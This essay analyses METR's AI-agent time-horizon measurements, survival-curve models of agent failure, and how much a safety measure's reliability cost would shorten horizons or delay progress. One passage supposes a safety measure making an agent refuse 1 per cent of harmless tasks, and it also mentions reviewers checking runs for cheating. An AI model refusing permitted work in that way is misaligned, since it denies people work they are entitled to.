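GLM-4.5 Air came first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest. Its lead on the shortest tasks was well within the margin of error, but on the longest it trailed MiniMax M2.5 by 16 points. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were about a point apart on short tasks and 20 points apart on long ones. The paper describes Llama as climbing to third or fourth place, but its results put Llama sixth. The comparison shows that two agents can have almost the same score on short tasks and very different scores on long ones. It can't show what safety training does, because these are different models.

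The results for individual models give further reason to doubt that reliability generally falls faster than the constant-rate formula predicts. On tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, eight of the ten models did better than the formula predicts from their short-task success rates, while GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B did worse. Average success was also slightly higher on the longest tasks than on tasks of this length.

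The paper also cites runs that ended before the agent had finished the first subtask as evidence that errors build on one another. For GLM-4.5 Air, these rose from 1 per cent on the shortest tasks to 25 per cent on the longest. A simpler explanation is that long tasks have harder beginnings. The harness may also have reduced recovery, because it stopped any run in which the agent made the same tool call three times within six steps.

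The second harness gave agents a notepad that stayed in view throughout the run, to keep them from forgetting earlier information. It did not clearly help any model on longer tasks, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score by 0.14. The paper suggests that writing and rereading the notes used up steps and context.

Some agents fail less gradually. Chen and colleagues describe results from Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes over more than 20 million tokens. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the model's context filling up. An average error rate describes such an agent poorly, because most of its errors occur in a few disastrous runs.

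### How these effects change a small penalty

These studies did not compare the same model before and after safety training. They can show how errors behave during a run, but the consequences for a safety measure have to be inferred.

The horizon shrinks most when the agent recovers from fewer of its errors or makes errors it can't repair. A good agent can complete long tasks mostly because it repairs its mistakes, so a small drop in its recovery rate matters more than an equal drop in first-attempt accuracy. A fall in the recovery rate from 99 to 98 per cent doubles the share of errors left unrepaired, which halves the horizon. Recovery reduces the harm from extra errors only when those errors are easy to notice and undo.

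Self-conditioning increases the number of errors that a safety measure adds, but it doesn't necessarily increase the proportion of the horizon lost. Suppose an agent starts with an error rate of 1 per cent, and every percentage point of errors in its history adds half a point to that rate. Over a long run the rate settles at 2 per cent. If a safety measure raises the starting rate to 1.1 per cent, the rate settles at 2.2 per cent. Self-conditioning has doubled the increase caused by the measure from 0.1 to 0.2 points, but it has also doubled the error rate without the measure, so the horizon still shrinks by about 9 per cent. The proportional loss would be greater if past errors led to new ones only above a certain error rate and the safety measure pushed the agent past it.

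A safety measure that makes every step riskier shortens an agent's horizon more if the risk per step falls during the run than if it rises. When the risk is constant, doubling it shortens the horizon by 50 per cent. If the risk at each step instead grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, the total risk grows with the square of the task's length. Doubling the risk at every step then shortens the horizon by only 29 per cent, because the agent would have failed soon afterwards anyway. If the risk falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the steps taken, doubling it shortens the horizon by 75 per cent.

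The evidence doesn't settle which kind of agent is more common. The sharp drops found by Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that risk rises during a run. The slower decline of most models in *Beyond pass@1* suggests that risk falls, though it may only mean that some long tasks needed few steps.

When errors are concentrated in a few disastrous runs, a safety measure's effect on the success rate depends on which runs it affects. Extra mistakes by an agent that is already stuck in a loop don't change the success rate, because that run has already failed. But a measure that made agents slightly more likely to enter a loop would cause more runs to fail, even if it didn't change their accuracy on ordinary steps.

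## How time horizons are measured

To measure error and recovery rates directly, researchers have to decide what counts as a step, an error and a repair. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method that avoids these decisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records only whether an agent completes a task. It rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then works out the agent's time horizon from the results.

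### From human times to a curve

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. The people METR hires are new to the particular project, and someone who already knew it would often be faster. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

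METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results. A long task must also be hard to split up. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide the problems among themselves. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem. Later work in such a task depends on earlier work, so METR's suite is a reasonable place to look for compounding errors.

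METR then connects the model to a harness, which METR calls a scaffold, and tests the setup on a small set of practice tasks to remove failures unrelated to the model's ability. On the main set, the agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives a figure of about eight attempts per task for the original suite. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and rescore them if necessary.

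Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to each agent's results. If t is the length of a task in human time and h is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, the agent's chance of success is

1 / (1 + exp(β × log₂(t/h))).

When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of human time, going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of failure as going from four to eight.

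METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average slope on the original suite at roughly 0.6. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of failure, meaning the number of failures per success, by e to the power 0.6, or about 1.8. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours would have these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Failures per success | Success rate |
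|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.17 | 86% |
| 1 hour | 0.30 | 77% |
| 2 hours | 0.55 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 1.00 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1.82 | 35% |
| 16 hours | 3.32 | 23% |

At this slope, the agent's 80 per cent horizon is 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon. With a constant error rate, it would be about a third. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

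A success rate of 50 per cent is an average across tasks of a given length, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. When METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon therefore depends both on which tasks an agent can do at all and on how consistently it does them. A slightly higher error rate per step would mostly affect consistency, and it can't lower the score on a task the agent already fails every time.

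### The published horizons

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. It used the new suite to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models, including these five:

| Model | 50% horizon in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
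| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The figures for the newest of these models are probably a little high. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following its data too closely. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

Horizons have since grown too long for the suite to measure well. A METR employee's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts that model's 80 per cent horizon at four hours.

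METR's next large update, published in November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement than on coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful.

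METR fits a trend to the horizons of leading models to estimate how long those horizons take to double. It found a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, from 2019 onwards, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The change of tasks accounts for some of the apparent speed-up, since the old suite gave 165 days from 2023 and 109 from 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time of METR's 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months, which is longer than 89 days but still well below the long-run figure.

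The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis but allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

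Such an error matters less when researchers compare two versions of one model. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, both horizons would be doubled, and the proportion lost to a safety measure would stay the same.

### Too few long tasks

The suite has few tasks at the lengths that now matter most. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original suite, but METR has human timings for only five of them and relies on estimates for the other 26.

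Opus 4.6 already completes many of the longest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that, of the 19 software engineering tasks in the data that were longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. The ten it solved only some of the time are the most likely to reveal a small loss of reliability.

The same problem affected earlier models at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range through which the best models' horizons rose that year. Solving one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved about 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50 per cent horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six of the two-to-four-hour tasks, most of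 which were cybersecurity contests, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model in cybersecurity for safety reasons, though nobody has confirmed this. If a safety measure made a model refuse cybersecurity tasks, or made it worse at them, the model's time horizon would fall even if it made no more errors than before on other work. Researchers would have to look at the individual runs to tell this apart from a general loss of reliability.

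The post also suggests that the exponential trend may come from METR's choice of a logistic curve, since average scores alone reproduce it. This objection is weaker. A METR employee replied, in a personal capacity, that the trend stays exponential with a different curve. Another commenter estimated each horizon only from tasks of nearly that length and found a similar trend, though with wider intervals. The logistic curve gives narrower intervals because it also uses results from much shorter and much longer tasks.

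But converting scores to hours does make small differences look large. A third commenter noted that Opus 4.5 averaged 75 per cent and GPT-5 averaged 70 per cent, while Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long. Readers might overlook the difference if they saw only the average scores, or not realise that it depends on five percentage points if they saw only the horizons.

### Where human time is a poor guide

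A horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR applied its method to nine existing benchmarks in 2025, although several had only rough estimates of human time. Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. For agents operating websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. Poor tools are one possible reason for the shorter horizons, since 75 per cent of the failures examined in one of these benchmarks were attributed to inaccurate mouse clicks. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

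On some benchmarks a time horizon means very little, because longer tasks are hardly any harder. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7 per cent of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 per cent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that questions about long videos take no more steps than questions about short ones. If so, a small extra risk at each step wouldn't accumulate as the videos got longer. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis when more than half the models have a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling the length raises their odds of failure by less than 28 per cent.

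Even on software tasks, an agent's steps don't correspond neatly to a person's minutes. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go that a person would build up gradually, and they have less to look up. The number of steps per hour of human time also varies with the kind of work, as the software and document tasks in *Beyond pass@1* showed. A horizon in hours therefore can't be converted into an error rate per step. Halving the horizon implies that the error rate has doubled only if the number of steps grows in proportion to human time and the error rate stays constant throughout the run.

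Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, as METR acknowledges. It involves other people and unwritten knowledge, and a program often can't score the result. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it.

Naam argues that the gap is very large. Using figures that Google and OpenAI released about their internal use of AI, he estimates that the 80 per cent horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The comparison is rough because the companies' tasks differ from METR's, a specialist may be up to ten times faster than METR's timings suggest, and the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. It is still a good reason not to assume that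 a loss measured on METR's suite matches the loss a customer would notice.

### Comparing two versions of one model

METR's method is good at tracking progress between generations of models. The horizon grew about ninetyfold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, so the trend is clear even though the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to more than double. The effect of a safety measure is harder to detect, because it might shorten the horizon by a tenth, or at worst by half. Halving the horizon of Opus 4.5, to 160 minutes, would put the new estimate just below the bottom of the old interval, and a loss of a tenth would leave it well inside.

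The published intervals overstate the uncertainty in a comparison between two versions of one model. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling both tasks and runs, so they include uncertainty about how the results would change with different tasks. Two versions of one model would attempt the same tasks, so much of this uncertainty would affect them equally. A researcher can compare their results task by task, which makes a small difference easier to detect.

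METR did something similar when it moved its evaluations from Vivaria, software it had developed itself, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute had built. It ran five models on the original tasks with both systems. The models had not changed, but their horizons had:

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
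| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

When METR compared the scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference. Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third, but the difference in its scores could have been due to chance. On the new suite, METR tested three models with both systems and found almost no difference. o3's horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect, so its earlier drop had disappeared. If a model's measured horizon rose or fell by a third after safety training, that change alone wouldn't show whether the training had caused it.

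Equal proportional losses of time horizon don't necessarily reflect equal losses of ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs than two-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Likewise, a slight loss of ability should be able to shorten a horizon drastically between two and 30 minutes, but much less above that range. The leading models' 50 per cent horizons are now far above 30 minutes, but a small model's may not be.

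METR also chooses and adjusts the harness for each model. This is sensible for finding out what each generation can do, but it could mislead in a test of safety training. If researchers tune the harness to the original model and then reuse it, the safety-trained version may do worse partly because the harness doesn't suit it. If they retune it for the safety-trained version, they may hide some of the loss. The fairest approach is probably to run both versions in more than one harness and see whether the difference persists.

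The measured horizon can also depend on the token limit. METR checks that each model had enough tokens, and in its earlier work it allowed enough for performance to level off. Suppose that safety training makes an agent check its work more often and use twice as many tokens. With a generous limit, the agent's horizon might stay the same or even lengthen, and the measurement wouldn't reflect the extra token use. With a tight limit, the agent would run out of tokens on long tasks, and METR's method would count those attempts as failures.

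## How success falls as tasks get longer

METR's logistic curve describes how an agent's success falls with task length, but it doesn't explain why. Other curves fit the same data about as well, and each suggests a different account of how agents fail. They also give different estimates of how much a loss of reliability shortens the horizon, and of how long a task can be if the agent must almost never fail.

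### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest curve. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, took it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is constant when the minutes are those a person would need for the task. If the rate is λ, the agent completes a task of length t with probability

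S(t) = exp(−λt).

This is the constant-error formula with human minutes in place of steps. It gives an agent a half-life of ln(2)/λ, which is its 50 per cent horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do the same again the next day. If it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25 per cent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

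Ord found that the exponential fitted METR's original data roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter fewer. He did not make a formal statistical comparison, and there were already signs that success falls more gradually than an exponential predicts. A constant hazard implies that the 80 per cent horizon is a third of the 50 per cent horizon, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter (15 minutes against 59). Ord put the difference within the margin of error. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reports that 80 per cent horizons were generally about a fifth as long as 50 per cent horizons. People departed even further from the exponential. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them 6 per cent at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20 per cent.

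### Hamilton's declining hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as the task goes on:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)ᵏ).

If k is 1, the model is Ord's exponential. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for ageing machines. If k is below 1, the hazard falls. For example, at k = 0.6 it drops by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far into the task.

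Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports these estimates as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and Hamilton's estimate for people as about 0.37. As models improved over the years, λ fell but k changed little.

These results persuaded Ord that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026). The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because an extra parameter always improves the fit, but k was significantly below 1 for every model. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a long 50 per cent horizon but an ordinary 80 per cent horizon. A lower k, closer to the human value, would have explained this, but its k was similar to that of other agents.

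The data don't show whether the Weibull or METR's logistic curve is better. Hamilton found that the logistic fitted slightly better. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tested several curves by predicting the results for each family of related tasks from the other families. The Weibull and the standard logistic did about equally well, and a logistic with the same slope for every model did best.

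The table shows how similar the Weibull and METR curves are for an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours. The Weibull curve has k = 0.6, and METR's curve has its average slope of 0.6. The two numbers measure different things and match by coincidence.

| Human time for the task | Exponential | Weibull | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 82% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 77% |
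| 2 hours | 71% | 63% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |

The Weibull curve and METR's curve differ by at most four percentage points here, so telling them apart would take a great many tasks.

### What each curve implies for a penalty

Suppose a safety measure lowers this agent's success rate on four-hour tasks from 50 to 25 per cent. Under the exponential model, its hazard rate has doubled, so the task length at which it succeeds half the time has fallen from four hours to two.

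Under the Weibull model, (λt)ᵏ is the total hazard up to time t. A fall in success from 50 to 25 per cent at four hours means that this total has doubled. If the measure doubles the hazard throughout the run, the horizon is divided by 2 to the power 1/k. With k = 0.6, that is a factor of about 3.2, so the horizon falls from four hours to 76 minutes.

METR's curve is based on the odds of failure, which rise from one failure per success to three. At a slope of 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies these odds by 1.8. If the odds triple at every task length, the effect is the same as making every task about 3.6 times as long, and the horizon falls to 67 minutes.

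Part of this disagreement comes from what the calculations assume about shorter tasks. If the odds of failure tripled for tasks of every length, success on 30-minute tasks would fall from 86 to 67 per cent, and the drop would be visible on ordinary benchmarks. If a safety measure instead added the same small risk to every minute of work, and this halved success on four-hour tasks, success on 30-minute tasks would fall only from 86 to 79 per cent.

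The choice of curve then matters much less:

| Curve | New horizon if the hazard or odds rise by the same factor throughout | New horizon if every minute carries the same extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 76 minutes | 99 minutes |
| METR's curve, slope 0.6 | 67 minutes | 104 minutes |

The last column is closest to the case of one extra error per thousand steps, if the number of steps grows in proportion to human time. There, the horizon shrinks by a factor of 2 to 2.4, whichever curve is right. The 80 per cent horizon shrinks by less under METR's curve, from 48 minutes to 28, because the extra risk has less time to build up.

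The way a small loss of success is spread across task lengths hardly affects the 50 per cent horizon, and only the steepness of the curve near that horizon matters. Each percentage point of success lost at the old horizon shortens the horizon by about 3 per cent under the exponential curve and nearly 5 per cent under the other two. The horizon shortens more when the curve is shallow, because tasks must be much shorter for the agent to regain the lost success.

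### Why the hazard seems to fall

A k below 1 may mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on, for instance because it makes its riskiest decisions at the start and then has mostly routine work to do. The same curve can also appear when no run gets safer, if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

In a hypothetical suite, half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of 16 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones. Its 50 per cent horizon on the whole suite is about three hours. If its overall hazard were constant, it would complete 25 per cent of six-hour tasks and 6 per cent of 12-hour tasks. It actually completes 39 and 30 per cent, because it can still do many of the easy ones. A single curve fitted to these results would therefore show a declining hazard, even though the hazard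 on each task is constant.

For a safety measure, the difference between these explanations can be large. Let the agent's hazard on task i be λᵢ. Its overall success at length t is then

S(t) = the average of exp(−λᵢt) over the tasks.

If a safety measure doubles the hazard on every task, success becomes the average of exp(−2λᵢt), which is S(2t). The agent now does as well on one-hour tasks as it used to do on two-hour tasks. The horizon at any success rate is exactly halved, whatever the shape of the curve. In the example, the half-lives fall from 16 hours to eight and from one hour to 30 minutes, and the 50 per cent horizon falls from three hours to an hour and a half. This result requires the mix of easy and hard tasks to be the same at every length.

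For a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, doubling the hazard divides the horizon by 3.2 if the hazard declines within each run, but only by 2 if the suite mixes tasks with different constant hazards. Success at the old horizon falls to 25 per cent in the first case. In the second it falls to 35 per cent, the agent's previous success rate on tasks twice as long. For success on the mixed suite to fall to 25 per cent, the measure would have to multiply every task's hazard by 3.2, which would also divide the horizon by 3.2. The cause of the curve's shape therefore matters most when predicting the new horizon from a known rise in the error rate. Someone who has measured success on tasks of many lengths can read the new horizon from the results.

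Ord overlooks this distinction in the online version of his 2025 essay. He says that lowering the hazard by some factor at all times lengthens every horizon by the same factor, whatever the curve. That holds for constant hazards and for mixtures of them. But if the hazard declines within each run and k is 0.6, halving the hazard would make the horizon 3.2 times as long.

### What repeated runs show

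Ord raised the possibility of mixed tasks in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao shows that curves of success against task length cannot rule it out if they are as shallow as METR's usually are. METR's type of curve is shallow enough if the 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, and on average it is about a fifth. Such a curve is even compatible with a hazard that rises during each run. Zhao also simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, and fitted a Weibull to the results. The estimated k was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's values for leading models.

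Hamilton's results therefore don't show that agents become safer as they work. The low k for people is ambiguous too, since METR's data combine people of different abilities. Errors in the human times can have a similar effect. If METR records a four-hour task as taking two hours, the task looks twice as risky per minute as it is. Errors this large could be common, since METR found that 80 per cent of its expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

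Tasks of the same length evidently differ a good deal in how hard they are for a particular agent. If they were all equally hard, an agent that attempted the same task several times would often succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 per cent of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. The standard curve predicts about 60 per cent, assuming that runs are independent.

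Zhao used this agreement between runs to look for a hazard that declines within a run. If an agent completes a task with probability exp(−λᵢt), it succeeds in both of two independent attempts with probability exp(−2λᵢt), as if its hazard had doubled. If hazards are constant, the task length at which the agent has an even chance of succeeding twice should therefore be half its ordinary horizon. If hazards decline within runs, that length should be less than half the ordinary horizon.

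For leading models, however, Zhao estimated that the two-success horizon was only 1.2 to 1.7 times shorter than the ordinary one. None of the main analyses found clear evidence of a declining hazard, and several suggested a rising one. Another analysis that Zhao cites found that the horizon for four successes out of four was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, while constant hazards would make it four times shorter.

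A safety measure that doubled the hazard would square the agent's success rate on each task. For Claude Opus 4.6, this would reduce the horizon to the two-success horizon, which on Zhao's figures is a fall from about 11 hours to 7.7, or 31 per cent (interval 18 to 47 per cent). The loss is less than half because the model always solves or always fails many tasks in the suite, and squaring a success rate of 100 per cent or zero doesn't change it. A measure that added the same risk to every minute of work would also affect the tasks the model always solves, so the loss could be greater.

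Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and its conclusions depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Attempts launched together may have the same outcome because they share a technical fault. Zhao tried to avoid this by comparing attempts from different batches, but could do so for only some models. In METR's newer suite, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. A rising hazard might also mean only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Zhao suggests settling the matter by giving agents the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each.

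If a safety measure doubled the hazard on every task, the 50 per cent horizon on METR's suite would probably shrink by about half or less. The Weibull model's estimate that it would shrink by a factor of 3.2 depends on the hazard declining within runs, and there is little sign that it does.

### The 99 per cent horizon

At higher success rates, the curves move much further apart. These are the horizons they give for the agent with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours:

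| Required success rate | Exponential | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 10 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 71 seconds |

With these round numbers, METR's 99 per cent horizon is about six times the Weibull's. The gap depends on the fitted values, and Ord reports that it was twentyfold in Hamilton's analysis. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data. Much useful work needs 99 per cent reliability, but he still concludes that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain".

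More results of the usual kind wouldn't help much. A fitted curve has only two parameters, and tasks of all lengths determine them together, so its value at 99 per cent depends partly on how the agent does at tasks hundreds of times longer. Results on short tasks also affect the rest of the curve. METR's curve predicts that an able agent will almost never fail very short tasks, so a few such failures make the whole curve shallower. To show the size of the effect, METR altered the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

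Conversely, a safety measure that made an agent fail a few very short tasks, and changed nothing else, could raise its measured 50 per cent horizon. Researchers comparing a model before and after safety training should therefore check its success rate at each task length as well as its horizon. Fitting reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.

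Researchers would need a different set of tasks to measure a 99 per cent horizon directly. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. If the tasks were too alike, they might not include the kind that the agent fails in real use. The share of tasks that were faulty or wrongly scored would also have to be far below 1 per cent. If 2 per cent were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98 per cent, and every model's 99 per cent horizon would be measured as zero.

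A safety measure could have the same effect as those faulty tasks. Suppose it makes an agent refuse 1 per cent of harmless tasks, regardless of length. The agent's four-hour horizon at 50 per cent shrinks by about five minutes, too small a change for any existing test to detect. But its 99 per cent horizon falls to zero, because it now completes at most 99 per cent of even the shortest tasks.

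## Pricing a safety measure in time horizon

Suppose a developer measures a model's 50 per cent horizon before and after safety training, on the same tasks and in the same harness, and finds that it fell from four hours to two. The developer could report that the training halved the horizon. Developers more often report the drop in a benchmark score. None of the studies cited here reports a safety measure's effect on time horizon, so the losses below are hypothetical.

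Benchmark points are hard to compare because the same loss produces a different number on every test. On METR's curve, with its average slope, a safety measure that halves a four-hour horizon lowers success on four-hour tasks by 15 points, from 50 to 35 per cent, and on half-hour tasks by 9 points, from 86 to 77 per cent. If the measure also halved a later model's 64-hour horizon, success on half-hour tasks would fall only from 98.5 to 97.3 per cent. On those tasks, the developer would report a loss of 9 points for the first model and about 1 point for the second, although each had lost half its horizon.

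A horizon is also easier to relate to the work people delegate. A manager who learns that the horizon has fallen from four hours to two has some idea which jobs to take back from the agent, but could not work that out from a loss of 9 points. METR originally argued for the metric, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, on the grounds that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills that single steps require. A small loss of reliability per step would make that weakness worse.

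### Converting the ratio into a delay

If the leading models' horizons double every D days, a developer can work out how long ago those models had the shortened horizon:

delay = D × log₂(horizon before / horizon after).

The logarithm is the number of times the measure has halved the horizon. The table uses three doubling times: 89 days for models released since 2024, about four months (120 days) from several later analyses, and 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

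| Horizon lost | Halvings | Delay at 89 days | Delay at 120 days | Delay at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 14 days | 18 days | 30 days |
| 25% | 0.42 | 37 days | 50 days | 81 days |
| 50% | 1.00 | 89 days | 120 days | 196 days |
| 75% | 2.00 | 178 days | 240 days | 392 days |
| 90% | 3.32 | 296 days | 399 days | 651 days |

Expressing a loss of horizon as a delay is useful because developers already measure the effects of other safety measures in days. At a doubling time of four months, a two-week halt in progress sets a developer back about as much as an 8 per cent shorter horizon. The delay can also be compared with a developer's lead over its rivals. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival could halve its model's horizon and still be two months ahead. A company two weeks ahead would lose its lead if a safety measure shortened the horizon by a tenth.

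A time horizon has no upper limit, unlike an accuracy score, but METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was using in mid-2026. A developer whose model is beyond that point can't tell how much a safety measure shortens the model's horizon until someone builds longer tasks.

Treating equal ratios as equal losses faces a deeper objection. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each extra unit is always the same increase. For example, Fithian found that AIs find 30-minute tasks hardly more difficult than two-minute ones. Converting the ratio into a delay avoids part of the problem, because it relies on how long developers took to lengthen the horizon, not on how much ability they added. But the conversion works only if each doubling of the horizon took about as long as the last. A small model that lost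 horizon between two and 30 minutes might regain it sooner than the formula predicts.

### Choosing the trend

The choice of doubling time changes the calculated delay by a factor of 2.2, so a developer can make a safety measure's delay look smaller by picking the shortest doubling time. Using different task suites for the two measurements would distort the result more. When METR introduced its new suite, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent without any change to the model. At a doubling time of 89 days, that increase equals 56 days of progress, which is more than the delay from losing a quarter of the horizon.

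The trend may also have changed recently. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the speed-up on the company's own benchmark index as 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, a loss of reliability that used to set a developer back four months would now set it back about two. The developer would still fall just as far behind in a race, because a rival would progress as much in two months as it used to in four. The estimate is also hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and the index covers tasks that are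 easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

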